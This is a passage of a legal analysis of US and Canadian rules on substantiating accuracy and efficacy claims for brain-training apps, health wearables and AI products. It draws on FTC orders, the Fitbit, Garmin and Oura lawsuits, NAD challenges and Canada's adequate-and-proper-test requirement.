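Carrot Neurotechnology had better evidence than any of these companies, but the FTC still found it inadequate. Its app, Ultimeyes, was an eyesight-training game that cost $5.99 to $9.99. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company told athletes they would "Achieve Peak Athletic Performance" and older people that they could reverse the effects of ageing eyes.

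Much of the support came from a study of 37 players on the University of California, Riverside, baseball team, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Current Biology* in 2014. The company reported that visual acuity rose by 31% among those who trained with the game, and that seven of them reached 20/7.5, meaning they could read from 20 feet what a person with normal sight reads from 7.5. It also advertised four to five extra wins. A psychologist on the project got that number by estimating how much more the players' batting had improved than it normally would, converting the difference into runs with a standard baseball formula, and comparing the result with the runs the team's pitchers had allowed.

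Each step in the calculation adds an assumption. The estimated wins depend on a guess about how much the players would have improved anyway, and players who know they have had special training may also practise harder or bat with more confidence. Even if the calculation were sound, it would concern young athletes with excellent sight, so it couldn't show that the game helps a 60-year-old read a menu.

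The FTC received 77 comments after it announced the settlement in September 2015, many of them from researchers in the field. Some objected that the studies had passed peer review, that nobody can blind people to the fact that they are playing a video game, and that the order would discourage research. The agency replied in its *Commission Letter Addressing Public Comments* (2016) that peer reviewers may never see flaws in the design or errors in the data that an investigation turns up, and that a good study may support some claims but not the advertised ones. It also explained that a control group can play a similar game without the active ingredient, so that participants do not know whether they are playing the version under test.

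The letter's most damaging point came from Aaron Seitz, the company's chief scientist and co-owner. In a 2014 paper, Seitz and a colleague had written that future double-blind studies with an active control group were "essential" for determining whether this kind of training works, which is hard to reconcile with advertising its results as scientifically shown. The FTC also charged the company with failing to adequately disclose that Seitz, whose research supported the product, co-owned the business.

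The agency's reply is less satisfying where it relies on non-public information from its investigation, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency found specific errors in the baseball study or only thought the design was too weak.

Lumosity was a much bigger business. Its maker, Lumos Labs, sold subscriptions to more than 40 "brain training" games, at prices from $14.95 a month to $299.95 for a lifetime. An algorithm could put together each session based on the user's preferences and past results. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) covers claims that the games improved performance at school, at work and in sport, delayed dementia, and reduced the cognitive effects of conditions such as stroke. The company also bought search keywords related to memory, dementia and Alzheimer's disease, so some of its advertisements would have reached people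 already worried about them.

Lumos Labs also had studies, some with control groups. One study it advertised included 1,204 students from 40 schools, and those who added Lumosity to their lessons improved more than the others on a set of cognitive tests. The FTC's complaint didn't assess the studies individually, but the likely problem is that better scores on cognitive tests don't establish better grades, let alone faster reflexes in a goalkeeper. Another study, of people with mild cognitive impairment, had 16 participants in its training group.

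The company relied heavily on testimonials for its claims about sport. A lacrosse goalkeeper credited Lumosity with faster reactions, and a martial artist said fights seemed to slow down. Of the 160 testimonials in the company's online marketing, 46 came from contests with prizes such as an iPad. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't adequately disclosed this.

Lumosity also gave users a composite score, the Lumosity Performance Index (formerly the Brain Performance Index). The FTC's charges concern the training's effects on people outside the games. They don't cover whether the index measured anything, which is the question with a readiness score.

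### False claims, missing proof and what the orders require

The FTC often alleges falsity and lack of substantiation in a single count. It charged that the benefit claims for Ultimeyes and Lumosity were false *or* unsubstantiated when the companies made them, leaving readers unsure which of the two the evidence supports. For the claims of scientific proof, the FTC alleged only falsity, because a company that says studies prove a benefit when they don't is making a false statement.

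| Product | Main allegation | Evidence required for the central claims | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp | Missing proof, plus a deceptive claim that science had proven its accuracy | Human clinical testing of the device | $17,963 |
| Mole Detective | Missing proof | Blinded human testing in actual use, on a representative range of skin lesions | $3,930 from the original developer |
| Instant Blood Pressure | Readings less accurate than a cuff's, contrary to the advertising | Human testing in actual use, across a representative range of pressures and people | $595,945 judgment, suspended |
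| Breathometer | Missing proof, and readings that were often too low | Federal traffic-safety test protocols, for accuracy claims about driving decisions | Full refunds |
| Ultimeyes | Benefits false or unsubstantiated; proof claims false | Randomised, double-blind, adequately controlled human testing | $150,000 |
| Lumosity | Benefits false or unsubstantiated; proof claims false | Randomised, controlled human testing, blinded as far as practicable | $2 million paid of a $50 million judgment |

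Whatever the complaint alleges, the main provision of these orders is based on a lack of evidence, so the companies may make the claim again if it isn't misleading and they have the required evidence when they make it. Aura, for example, could advertise a cuffless blood-pressure app if the app worked and Aura had the tests to show it.

The type of evidence required depends on the type of claim. The orders on moles, blood pressure and breath alcohol require accuracy tests, and none requires random assignment to support the measurement itself. The orders on Ultimeyes and Lumosity do require random assignment, because those companies claimed their products changed the people who used them. Kelley Drye's *The Carrot and the Stick* quotes the Ultimeyes wording and notes that even Ohlhausen, who often worried about regulatory overreach, supported that order.

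Aura's order contains both standards. If the company claims that a device improves health, it needs randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials whenever qualified experts would generally require them. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) with Lumos Labs requires randomised testing for claims about school, work, sport, ageing and health conditions. For claims about performance on everyday tasks, it requires only competent and reliable scientific evidence of whatever kind the field accepts. The order doesn't explain why the standards differ, and the difference is odd because improvement on an everyday task, such as remembering where you left your keys, seems no easier to prove than improvement at work.

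### Workado and the borrowed accuracy figure

The Workado case is the most instructive one for a wearable advertised as "95% accurate", even though it concerned a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The paid version cost $49 a month. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on output from several AI systems and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

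According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and did not train it further. The students had trained the model, whose name included the word "academic", on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text, but sold the tool mainly to people checking marketing copy and did no testing of its own on that kind of writing.

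The students had tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. The best overall accuracy they reported was 74.5%. The model identified AI-generated text only 53.2% of the time.

These two numbers answer different questions, and the FTC itself blurred them. In its press release the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and in the complaint it compared the tool to a coin toss. Overall accuracy counts correct answers on all texts, whereas 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Suppose that both figures came from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, and call the share of human texts it judged correctly *h*. Then

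0.5 × 53.2% + 0.5 × *h* = 74.5%,

which makes *h* about 96%. A coin would wrongly accuse half of all human writers, while this model would accuse about one in 25. It would be a poor detector of AI text, but not a random one.

Workado's claim fails on either figure, because both are far below 98.3%. In a single count, the FTC charged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Lack of substantiation is the stronger ground, since Workado had no evidence for the use it advertised. A sports app could make the same mistake by licensing a model its developers had tested on treadmill runners and advertising their accuracy figure to mountain trail runners.

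The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 adapts the usual wording to AI. Workado's evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", and timeliness doesn't appear in the corresponding standards for Lumosity or Instant Blood Pressure. The addition makes sense for a detector whose results can go out of date when a new chatbot appears. The company must also keep:

- the test data, with records of where it came from and how many examples of each type it contained
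- records of how it kept training data out of the test
- its reasons for thinking the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- its statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which are tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer.

A maker of sleep-staging software could use this list almost unchanged.

The order requires no payment, but Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make independent testing mandatory. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence sufficient. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had also outlined a duty to post a description of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. One of the final order's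 definitions still mentions this duty, but the operative provisions do not impose it, so customers must rely on the FTC to check the evidence.

### What the FTC pursues now

The FTC issued the Workado order under the Trump administration, which has told the agency to go easier on AI companies in some respects. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a July 2025 plan that directed the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to undo any that unduly burden AI innovation.

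In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The earlier complaint had treated the service as unlawful because users could produce fake reviews with it. The FTC now concluded that this wasn't a violation, since nobody had alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself or had reason to know that its users would break the law with them. The decision does little to help a company that exaggerates its own product's accuracy, because *Rytr* concerned what customers might do with the software rather than what the company had told them, which was the issue in the Workado case.

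Later cases fit that distinction. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold advertisers an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations their devices had picked up. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of marked-up email lists from data brokers. This is a plain falsity case, because testing can't substantiate a feature that doesn't exist. The proposed orders require Cox to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC also still pursues claims of scientific proof, as in its settlement over TruHeight, the supplement advertised as "clinically proven" to make children taller.

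Fleischaker notes that many of the recent AI cases involve claims made to businesses. In several, the FTC also charged vendors that had supplied the misleading marketing materials. A firm that licenses a sleep algorithm to ring makers and gives them a sales sheet promising 95% accuracy could face the same charge.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. As DiResta summarises it, a company may deceive people if it misrepresents how likely its AI is to give wrong answers, though a wrong answer doesn't necessarily break the law. Under that approach, the maker of an AI coach could admit that the coach makes mistakes, but would run a risk if it advertised those mistakes as rare without having counted them.

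### Limits on money and on the choice of court

Even when the FTC wins, buyers may recover little. Lumos Labs paid only $2 million of its $50 million judgment because of its finances, and Aura didn't have to pay its judgment of nearly $600,000 unless it had misstated its finances. The FTC also can't fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act, as it told commenters on the Ultimeyes case, but fines become possible once a company violates an order.

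The Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's options further in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The FTC had brought the Lumosity, Instant Blood Pressure and Mole Detective cases under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which courts had long let it use to recover money. The Court held that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not monetary relief such as restitution. The FTC can still negotiate payments, and under Section 19 it can seek refunds if a company has broken one of its trade rules, such as those on telemarketing or business opportunities. An inflated accuracy figure for a smart ring usually doesn't break one of these rules. Section 19 probably helps to explain why the proposed order against Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about the income its products would bring, includes an $18 million judgment.

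The remaining route to refunds for that kind of claim is slower. The FTC has to obtain an order in an in-house proceeding, then go to court and show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. *Intuit v. FTC*, the Fifth Circuit's TurboTax ruling of March 2026, threatens this route because it requires the agency to bring contested false-advertising cases in federal court from the start. Together, the two decisions may leave the FTC able to stop a false accuracy claim in that circuit but unable to get refunds for buyers unless the company agrees to pay.

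The ruling could also matter outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the three states the Fifth Circuit covers. The FTC Act lets a company appeal an in-house order in any circuit where it does business, so a wearable maker based in Boston or San Francisco that sells nationwide could appeal to the Fifth Circuit.

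## Lawsuits by consumers and competitors

The FTC can win a case by showing that a company lacked adequate evidence when its advertisement ran. In California and many other places, a buyer who sues has to prove that the claim was false or misleading. Proving this is much harder when the claim is about a score whose formula only the company knows.

### What a buyer has to prove

In the leading California case, *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a state appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false or misleading. An advocacy group had argued that King Bio's homeopathic remedies had no scientific support and that the company should have to prove they worked. The group hadn't tested the products, and it lost. A California statute lets the attorney general and certain other officials demand an advertiser's evidence, but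 the legislature hadn't given private plaintiffs that power. The court thought this limit protected advertisers from harassment.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, followed this rule in *Kwan v. SanMedica* (2017). SanMedica had advertised that its supplement raised growth hormone levels by an average of 682%. Kwan sued on the ground that such claims lacked good evidence, and the court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The Third Circuit had reached a similar result under New Jersey law in *Franulovic v. Coca-Cola* (2010), a case about a green tea drink that supposedly burned calories.

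Courts disagree about how to handle cases in which both the buyer and the company have evidence. In *In re GNC* (2015), a case about joint supplements, the Fourth Circuit held that buyers who call a health claim literally false must allege that all reasonable experts agree it is false. A seller with the support of one reasonable scientist could therefore defeat that kind of claim. By contrast, in *Sonner v. Schwabe* (2018), a case about a ginkgo supplement, the Ninth Circuit treated conflicting expert evidence as an ordinary factual dispute for a jury. Published studies of sleep trackers often reach conflicting results, so which approach a court follows could determine whether a sleep-tracker case reaches trial.

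### A score that nobody has studied

Suppose a company sells a watch with a daily "resilience score" and advertises that the score shows how well your body can handle stress that day. Nobody, including the company, has ever tested whether it does.

The FTC could ask the company for its evidence, find none, and charge it with making an unsubstantiated claim, but a California buyer would have to prove that the score doesn't show how well a body handles stress. The buyer would have no studies to cite, and the formula is secret. The buyer could demand the formula during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but the complaint would first need enough facts to make falsity plausible. Paying for a study might not settle the matter, because there is no agreed reference method for measuring resilience and the company's experts could dispute whichever method the researchers chose.

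So a company that never tests its score may be safer from customer lawsuits than one that tests it and publishes a mediocre result, which is a bad incentive. The rule is still reasonable, because without it any buyer could sue a company over a claim that may well be true. The FTC can use its judgement about which of these cases to bring, whereas a private lawyer hoping for a fee has less reason to be selective.

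The buyer has a much stronger case if the company calls the score "clinically validated". That is a claim about studies, so the buyer can prove it false by showing that no study exists. A California court probably wouldn't let a buyer extend this reasoning to every factual claim by arguing, as the FTC does, that such claims imply the advertiser has grounds for them. That would give private plaintiffs almost exactly the power *King Bio* denied them.

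### The Fitbit sleep-tracking case

The buyers in *Brickman v. Fitbit* had a published study of the product, and their case got much further. James Brickman of Florida and Margaret Clingman of California had bought Fitbit trackers. Fitbit promised on the boxes that the devices would track "hours slept", "times woken up" and "quality of sleep". The models in dispute, the Ultra, One and Flex, detected movement with an accelerometer. The buyers argued that they had paid extra for sleep tracking and got a device that could only measure movement.

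Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already rejected Fitbit's argument that the promises were puffery. In November 2017, he let the case proceed as a class action for buyers in California and Florida. He explained in *Brickman v. Fitbit, Inc* (2017) that Fitbit had put the same promises on every box and used the same algorithms in every model, so the main question could be answered for all buyers at once. Fitbit objected that people might understand "tracks sleep" in different ways, but Donato thought the phrases on the box were plain English, unlike a vague term such as "all natural".

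The buyers' class claims included negligent misrepresentation under California law. A company's grounds for a statement matter to that claim, but the buyers would still have to show that the statement was false.

Fitbit had also asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants only when no real factual dispute needs a trial. It argued mainly that sleep scientists themselves use actigraphy, the practice of inferring sleep from movement. Naresh Punjabi, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, testified for the buyers that people stop moving well before their brain waves show sleep and start moving again before they wake. In his view, actigraphy might give a "crude approximation" of total sleep time but could not give valid information about sleep quality. The *Order re Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017) left this dispute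 for a jury.

Both sides were partly right about actigraphy, which estimates sleep from movement. Scientists do use it, but that doesn't make it suitable for every measurement Fitbit listed on the box. A rough total of hours slept is a weaker claim than a count of awakenings, because a movement sensor can easily fail to detect that someone lying still is awake.

The buyers' second expert, Hawley Montgomery-Downs of West Virginia University, had tested Fitbit's accuracy before the lawsuit. Her peer-reviewed 2012 study found that the device correctly labelled an average of only 19.8% of the wearer's waking time as awake, a measure called specificity. At that rate, someone who lay awake for an hour would see about 12 minutes of it in the app.

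Fitbit tried to exclude Montgomery-Downs's testimony, arguing that she favoured studies that agreed with her own. She had discounted three others: one compared the tracker with a sleep diary, another compared it with a different movement sensor, and the third appeared in a journal that charged authors for publication. Donato thought that Fitbit could raise its complaint in cross-examination, but that it wasn't a reason to keep the testimony from a jury.

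The two buyers also described their own experience. Brickman's tracker had recorded sleep while he was awake watching television, and Clingman's had done so while she was pushing a grocery cart. Fitbit argued that only an expert could testify about performance. Donato replied that it "hardly takes an expert" to notice that a device has recorded a shopper as asleep. These anecdotes couldn't establish an error rate, but they were direct evidence of errors. A buyer of a resilience score couldn't easily provide such evidence, because nobody knows from experience that a score of 64 should have been 71.

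### What the Fitbit buyers had lost

Fitbit also relied on a survey reporting that sleep tracking hadn't influenced 56.3% of purchasers in their decision to buy. Donato pointed out that nearly half might therefore have been influenced. A footnote in the summary judgment order weakens the survey further. The survey asked about the feature's importance only if people remembered that their device had it, and of the 206 who did, 131 (64%) said it had influenced them.

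Those numbers imply a sample of about 300. About 94 of the 169 people whom Fitbit counted as uninfluenced didn't recall the feature. They may belong in that group, since people probably didn't buy the device for a feature they forgot. But a court can learn little from them about how buyers who noticed the promise reacted to it.

The buyers measured their loss as a price premium, the extra amount people paid because of the disputed feature. They proposed comparing the prices of Fitbit devices with and without sleep tracking, adjusting for other differences. For example, if a hypothetical tracker with the feature cost $100, a similar one without it cost $80, and a better display accounted for $5 of the gap, the premium would be $15 per device. This method doesn't require that bad sleep data physically harmed anyone.

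Fitbit replied that damages should be zero because sleep tracking was just an algorithm applied to data the device already collected, so the feature had cost it nothing. Donato rejected this because the buyers' loss depended on what they paid, whatever the feature cost Fitbit. This matters for AI products generally because adding another score to an existing app may cost a company very little while letting it charge more.

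The buyers had shown that a jury could reasonably have found Fitbit's promises misleading, but the case settled before a verdict. Donato's *Settlement Order and Final Judgment* (2020) approved the settlement, which also covered buyers in several other states and in which Fitbit admitted nothing. The court awarded the buyers' lawyers about $6.9 million in fees and $151,611 in costs, and gave Brickman and Clingman $5,000 each for their work on the case. Donato held back a quarter of the lawyers' award until they had filed an accounting of what class members received.

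### Arbitration clauses and small settlements

The Fitbit settlement covered only people who had bought a device by October 27, 2014, when Fitbit added an arbitration clause to its terms of use. Such clauses typically require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and few people would do that over a $15 premium. A class action can make the same loss worth pursuing by combining thousands of cases. An arbitration clause can therefore protect a company from lawsuits over a weakly supported marketing claim.

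The arbitration clause affected a second case against Fitbit, which buyers filed in January 2016 over PurePulse, its heart rate technology. According to Fortune (2016), they alleged that the devices often recorded nothing at heart rates of 110 beats per minute or more, and that the readings they did produce were off by an average of 24.34 beats. An error of that size could make hard exercise look moderate. Fitbit responded that PurePulse gave "better overall heart rate tracking than cardio machines at the gym". That comparison didn't answer the allegation, because the gym machines might have been inaccurate too. In 2017 Donato sent most of the named buyers to arbitration, but one who had opted out of the clause could continue in court.

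Nike settled a class action over its FuelBand wristband in 2015. The buyers alleged that the band didn't track steps and calories as accurately as Nike had advertised. Nike denied wrongdoing and offered them a choice between $15 and a $25 gift card. That amount gives some indication of what an accuracy claim may be worth to one buyer, but it is almost no evidence of how accurate the product was.

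### Blood oxygen readings and darker skin

A claim about a device's accuracy can be true for most buyers but mislead others. In *Morales v. Apple*, filed in New York in December 2022, a buyer alleged that the Apple Watch's blood oxygen readings were less reliable for people with darker skin and that Apple hadn't disclosed this. The watch estimates oxygen from light that passes through skin, and pigment absorbs some of that light. According to Stanford Law School, the buyer sued under New York's consumer protection statutes and for breach of warranty, and Apple maintained that the measurements were not "intended for medical use".

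A federal judge dismissed the case against Apple in August 2023. The complaint drew on hospital research into pulse oximeters in general, which is a good reason to test a watch on people with different skin tones but doesn't establish how large the watch's own errors are. A buyer with side-by-side readings from the Apple Watch and a reliable reference would have had a stronger case. Apple's statement about medical use wouldn't fully rebut that evidence, since a wellness reading that works worse for some people is worth less to them.

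### Garmin's scale

Two class actions from 2026 show how plaintiffs now attack AI-assisted measurements. Both consist of allegations so far.

Victor Maurer sued Garmin in Illinois on May 29, 2026 over the Index S2, a smart scale bought for $149.99. Garmin advertises "accurate measurements for weight, weight trend, body fat percentage, BMI, and more". The scale sends a small electrical current up one leg and down the other. Muscle conducts the current better than fat does, so an algorithm can estimate body composition from the resistance and details such as age, sex and height. Maurer's lawyers argue in the complaint (*Maurer v. Garmin*, 2026) that the current largely misses the body above the waist, so the algorithm has to guess the rest. They also list posture, skin temperature, hydration and foot position as sources of error.

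This is a plausible explanation of why the scale might be inaccurate, but it doesn't establish how inaccurate it is. The lawyers cite research for that, comparing other methods with dual X-ray absorptiometry (DEXA), a scan that distinguishes fat, lean tissue and bone. One study covered three foot-to-foot scales, whose models the lawyers don't identify. They quote the researchers' conclusion as "Smart [S]cales are not accurate for body composition". The lawyers added the capital S, and they call Garmin's product the "Smart Scale" throughout the complaint, so the change makes a general conclusion look like a finding about the Index S2.

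Maurer's own comparison is also odd, because the complaint highlights that the scale gave a higher body mass index (BMI) than a DEXA scan. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so it doesn't depend on the electrical measurement. Maurer's lawyers concede that the scale is probably as reliable for weight as an ordinary one. The different BMI might therefore reflect a wrong height in the app or a change in weight between the two readings. The complaint also alleges that the body fat figures were wrong, which is much more relevant, but it doesn't give the two percentages.

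Even so, the word "accurate" is a problem for Garmin. If its body fat estimates are often off by several percentage points, many buyers would probably not call them accurate. Garmin could more easily defend an advertisement saying that the product shows rough changes over time.

### Does sleep tracking need brain sensors?

Madison Surber sued Oura in California on August 20, 2026, over its sleep-stage claims, including "95% Sleep Staging Accuracy." *Oura sued over its 95% sleep accuracy claim* (Popa, 2026) lists seven legal claims, including fraud and violations of California's two main advertising statutes. Surber wants damages and an order requiring prominent disclaimers.

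Surber's central argument is that sleep happens in the brain and a ring cannot measure brain activity. Sleep specialists define the stages of sleep by brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, and Surber's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm argue that a device without sensors for these signals "cannot track sleep or sleep cycles". This argument suits a class action because, if a court accepted it, it would apply to every ring and every wearer, and the lawyers wouldn't need to work out whose sleep was badly misread. Brickman's lawyers had already got past summary judgment with a similar theory about movement sensors.

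A ring can agree with a sleep laboratory without measuring the same signals if the signals it does measure vary with sleep stage. Oura explains that heart rate reaches its lowest points and breathing becomes very regular in deep sleep, whereas both become more variable in REM sleep. Surber's lawyers are right that the ring cannot directly measure brain activity, but they still need evidence that its estimates are inaccurate.

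The plaintiffs' main evidence is a 2025 study that found the ring 53.18% accurate at identifying sleep stages, which they compare to a coin flip. Oura replies that random guessing among four stages would be right only 25% of the time, and that recent studies of healthy adults report 70–79% agreement with polysomnography. Oura is correct about random guessing, but that is an easy standard to beat. Light sleep takes up roughly half of a typical adult's night, so a ring that labelled every moment "light sleep" would also be right about half the time. A result of 53% could therefore be quite poor, even though it is twice what random guessing would achieve.

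Surber could also use Oura's reply to make a better argument. If four-stage agreement is 70–79%, the claim of "95% Sleep Staging Accuracy" needs explaining. *Where Oura's 95% Sleep Accuracy Claim Actually Comes From* (Budhraja, 2026) traces the number to a study in which the ring recognised sleep, as opposed to wakefulness, 95% of the time. Budhraja writes for Sahha, a company that sells health-data software, so this account needs checking against the study. If it is right, Oura presented a sleep-detection result as a sleep-staging result, and Surber could argue that the claim is false without having to show that rings can't track sleep.

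Shawn Collins, a consumer protection lawyer not involved in the case, described a different weakness to MedCity News in *Why Oura's Sleep-Tracking Lawsuit Is Really About Trust* (2026). He said Surber implicitly accuses Oura of claiming to match polysomnography, which Oura expressly disclaims. That is a fair objection to the broadest reading of the advertising, since "95%" implies a gap. But it wouldn't help Oura much if the true gap were more than 20 percentage points.

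Collins also expects the case to depend on whether peer-reviewed studies substantiate the figure. Those studies will matter, but under *King Bio* Surber has the burden of proving that the 95% figure is wrong or misleading.

Oura may also argue that Surber never relied on the 95% claim. She bought a Ring 4 in May 2025 for $513.68, but her lawyers cite the later Ring 5's product page for that claim. Their account of her purchase mentions promises of accurate sleep-stage tracking but not the 95% figure. She could have seen the older claim of 79% agreement, which dates from 2022, but that figure is much closer to the results Oura cites.

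Online advertising could also make the class harder to certify. Fitbit printed the same words on every box, but Surber's lawyers allege that Oura used a Meta tool that automatically combines images, headlines and text into different advertisements for different people. They calculate that four versions of each of four elements allow 1,820 combinations. (Picking one version of each gives 256, which is still a large number.) They cite this number to show how widely Oura advertised, but Oura could use it to argue that buyers saw different claims. The lawyers' best answer is that every version conveyed the same message about accuracy.

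Calculating a price premium would also be harder than in the Fitbit case if every Oura ring tracks sleep stages, because there would be no cheaper version without the feature. An expert might instead ask people to choose between hypothetical rings with different prices and accuracy claims, then use their choices to estimate how much the 95% figure is worth to them.

Oura told MedCity News that it had developed its algorithm using more than 1,200 nights of data and that several independent studies had validated it. The company disputes the allegations and says it will defend the case, which was at an early stage when the article appeared in August.

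### How competitors attack "tests prove"

Competitors, but not consumers, can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The competitor must show that its rival made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it caused or threatened commercial harm, usually lost sales. Courts generally presume that a literally false statement deceived people, but if the statement is true but misleading, the competitor usually needs a consumer survey to prove deception. A competitor that wins can get a court order stopping the advertisement and sometimes damages or the rival's profits.

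As in consumer cases, the competitor normally has to prove falsity, but this is easier when the advertisement makes an establishment claim. *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992) concerned an advertisement claiming that tests proved Quaker State's motor oil protected engines better than its rivals. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster after a cold start. Castrol showed that oil left over from the last drive already protected those parts, and tests of engine wear found no advantage. The Second Circuit upheld an order against the claim, explaining that a competitor can prove such a claim false by showing either that the tests were too unreliable to support the conclusion or that they didn't establish what the advertisement said they did.

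The second approach suits wearables well. A company might have a good study showing that its band measures heart rate variability accurately, then advertise that tests prove the band prevents overtraining. A rival would only have to show that the study never tested this, not that the band fails to prevent overtraining. Oura's 95% line strongly implies a test by giving a percentage "compared to clinical sleep lab", even though it doesn't use the words "tests prove". A maker of brain-wave headbands that had lost sales to Oura could argue that the underlying test measured something other than sleep staging.

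The Third Circuit went a little further in *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), holding that a judge may treat a completely unsupported claim as false. The seller of an antacid called "Night Time Strength" had no evidence that it worked especially well at night. A competitor could try that argument against the resilience score in New Jersey or Pennsylvania, although it would probably fail if the company had even modest evidence.

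Wearable makers have the laboratories and the money to bring such cases, but attacking a rival's accuracy figures invites the rival to test theirs in return. Many of these products estimate the same things from similar sensors.

### Challenges before the National Advertising Division

A competitor that wants to avoid proving falsity can go to NAD instead, where the advertiser has to show a reasonable basis for its claim, as it would before the FTC. A challenge to an unstudied score could therefore succeed at NAD even if it would fail in court, because the company would have no evidence and NAD would recommend that it stop making the claim. The challenger doesn't have to commission a study, though a good one may help if the advertiser produces evidence of its own.

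The baby-monitor cases suggest how disputes over wearables would work. The National Advertising Division (NAD) found Horizon's tests of cry and laugh detection too limited, but in a private lawsuit, weak tests alone wouldn't have proved the claims false. NAD also doesn't always side fully with the challenger, as Owlet won only part of its challenge to Nanit.

NAD can't award money or compel anyone to take part, so buyers who overpaid can't get their money back through it. If a company refuses to participate or follow a recommendation, NAD's usual recourse is to refer the case to the FTC, which can demand the missing evidence itself.

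## The burden of proof outside the United States

Canadian law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, as NAD does, but adds penalties that can reach millions of dollars. British, European and Australian rules each differ. To compare them, suppose a smart ring maker starts advertising "95% accurate sleep tracking" in January and runs its first sleep-laboratory study in June. In the United States, the FTC could charge the company with lacking a reasonable basis for the claim when the advertising began, while a private plaintiff would usually have to prove the figure false or misleading.

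| System | Who proves what about the 95% | Must the evidence predate the advertisement? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The company proves that an adequate and proper test supports it | Yes |
| UK advertising code | The company produces documents that prove it | Yes |
| UK consumer law | The regulator shows that it is misleading | Not for a claim that turns out to be accurate |
| European Union | A court or authority may make the company prove it accurate | The directive sets no date |
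| Australia | The regulator can demand supporting documents but must still prove the claim false or misleading | Only for predictions and promises |

### Canada's testing rule

The Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) requires a company to base any claim about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life on an "adequate and proper test", and to prove that it did. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, explains in *Environmental claims and the Competition Act* (2025) that it must first prove the company made a performance claim to the public to promote a product or business. The company must then prove that it tested the product before making the claim. The Act separately bans false or misleading claims, but for those the Bureau has to prove the whole case.

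Canada's substantiation rule is about three decades older than the American one, which dates from the FTC's *Pfizer* decision. The Competition Bureau's *Substantiating Performance Claims* (2016) puts the Canadian rule's age at more than 75 years. The rule is also written into the statute, so Xlear's argument that the FTC Act never mentions substantiation would not work in Canada.

Imperial Brush, a maker of chimney-cleaning products, challenged the rule as a violation of free expression. The Competition Tribunal's *Decision Summaries CT-2006-010* (2008) reports that the Tribunal agreed that the rule restricts expression but found the restriction justified. The Tribunal fined the company C$25,000 and listed six factors for judging a test.

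Several of those factors matter for the ring. The test has to support the claim as an ordinary person would understand it, so if people take "sleep tracking" to include sleep stages, a study of whether the ring can distinguish sleep from waking isn't enough. The researchers must control outside influences or account for them, and use more than one independent sample where possible. The results don't have to be certain, but the company has to test regardless of its size or expected sales, so a start-up couldn't skip testing because it lacked the money. The FTC, by contrast, weighs the cost of developing evidence when it decides how much to require.

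The Bureau also advises, in its guidance on performance claims, that a test should be controlled and reflect how people use the product. For a ring, these two aims conflict somewhat. A sleep laboratory offers control, but most customers sleep without electrodes or a technician watching them. The Bureau gives the example of a company that tests a heat pump only in Southern Ontario, where winters are mild, and then advertises the energy savings nationwide. A ring maker that tested only healthy 25-year-olds would make much the same mistake.

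Canadian courts also interpret the word "test" quite literally. They have refused to count long use by consumers, technical manuals, anecdotes, or studies of similar products as tests. A ring maker couldn't rely on even a very good review showing that rings in general track sleep well.

Chatr Wireless, a phone company owned by Rogers, lost a case under this rule even though its claim was probably true. It had advertised "fewer dropped calls" than certain new competitors, which it inferred from its network technology. York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014) recounts that tests run after the advertisements appeared supported the claim, and an Ontario court rejected the charge that it was false or misleading. But the court ordered Chatr to pay C$500,000 for not testing the claim properly in advance, and held that knowing a claim is true from technical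 facts or expertise isn't enough.

Canada's testing requirement is stricter than US law. The seller of Judge Easterbrook's iodine bandage couldn't rely on an explanation of how it works and would need a test of some kind. A ring maker might reason that its new model must be at least as accurate as the old one because it has better sensors. That argument could help persuade the FTC, depending on what experts in the field would accept, but it closely resembles the one that failed for Chatr in Canada.

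The June study would still help the ring maker if it confirmed the 95%. The Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Bureau, had asked for a penalty of C$5 million to C$7 million against Chatr. The judge found that request unhelpful, partly because it ignored the later tests. Canadian courts set these penalties to make the company comply in future, and may not use them to punish it or deter others. The maximum for a company's first violation is now C$10 million or three times what it gained from the deception, whichever is greater. If the gain can't be determined, 3% of the company's worldwide revenue replaces the figure of three times the gain. The FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act.

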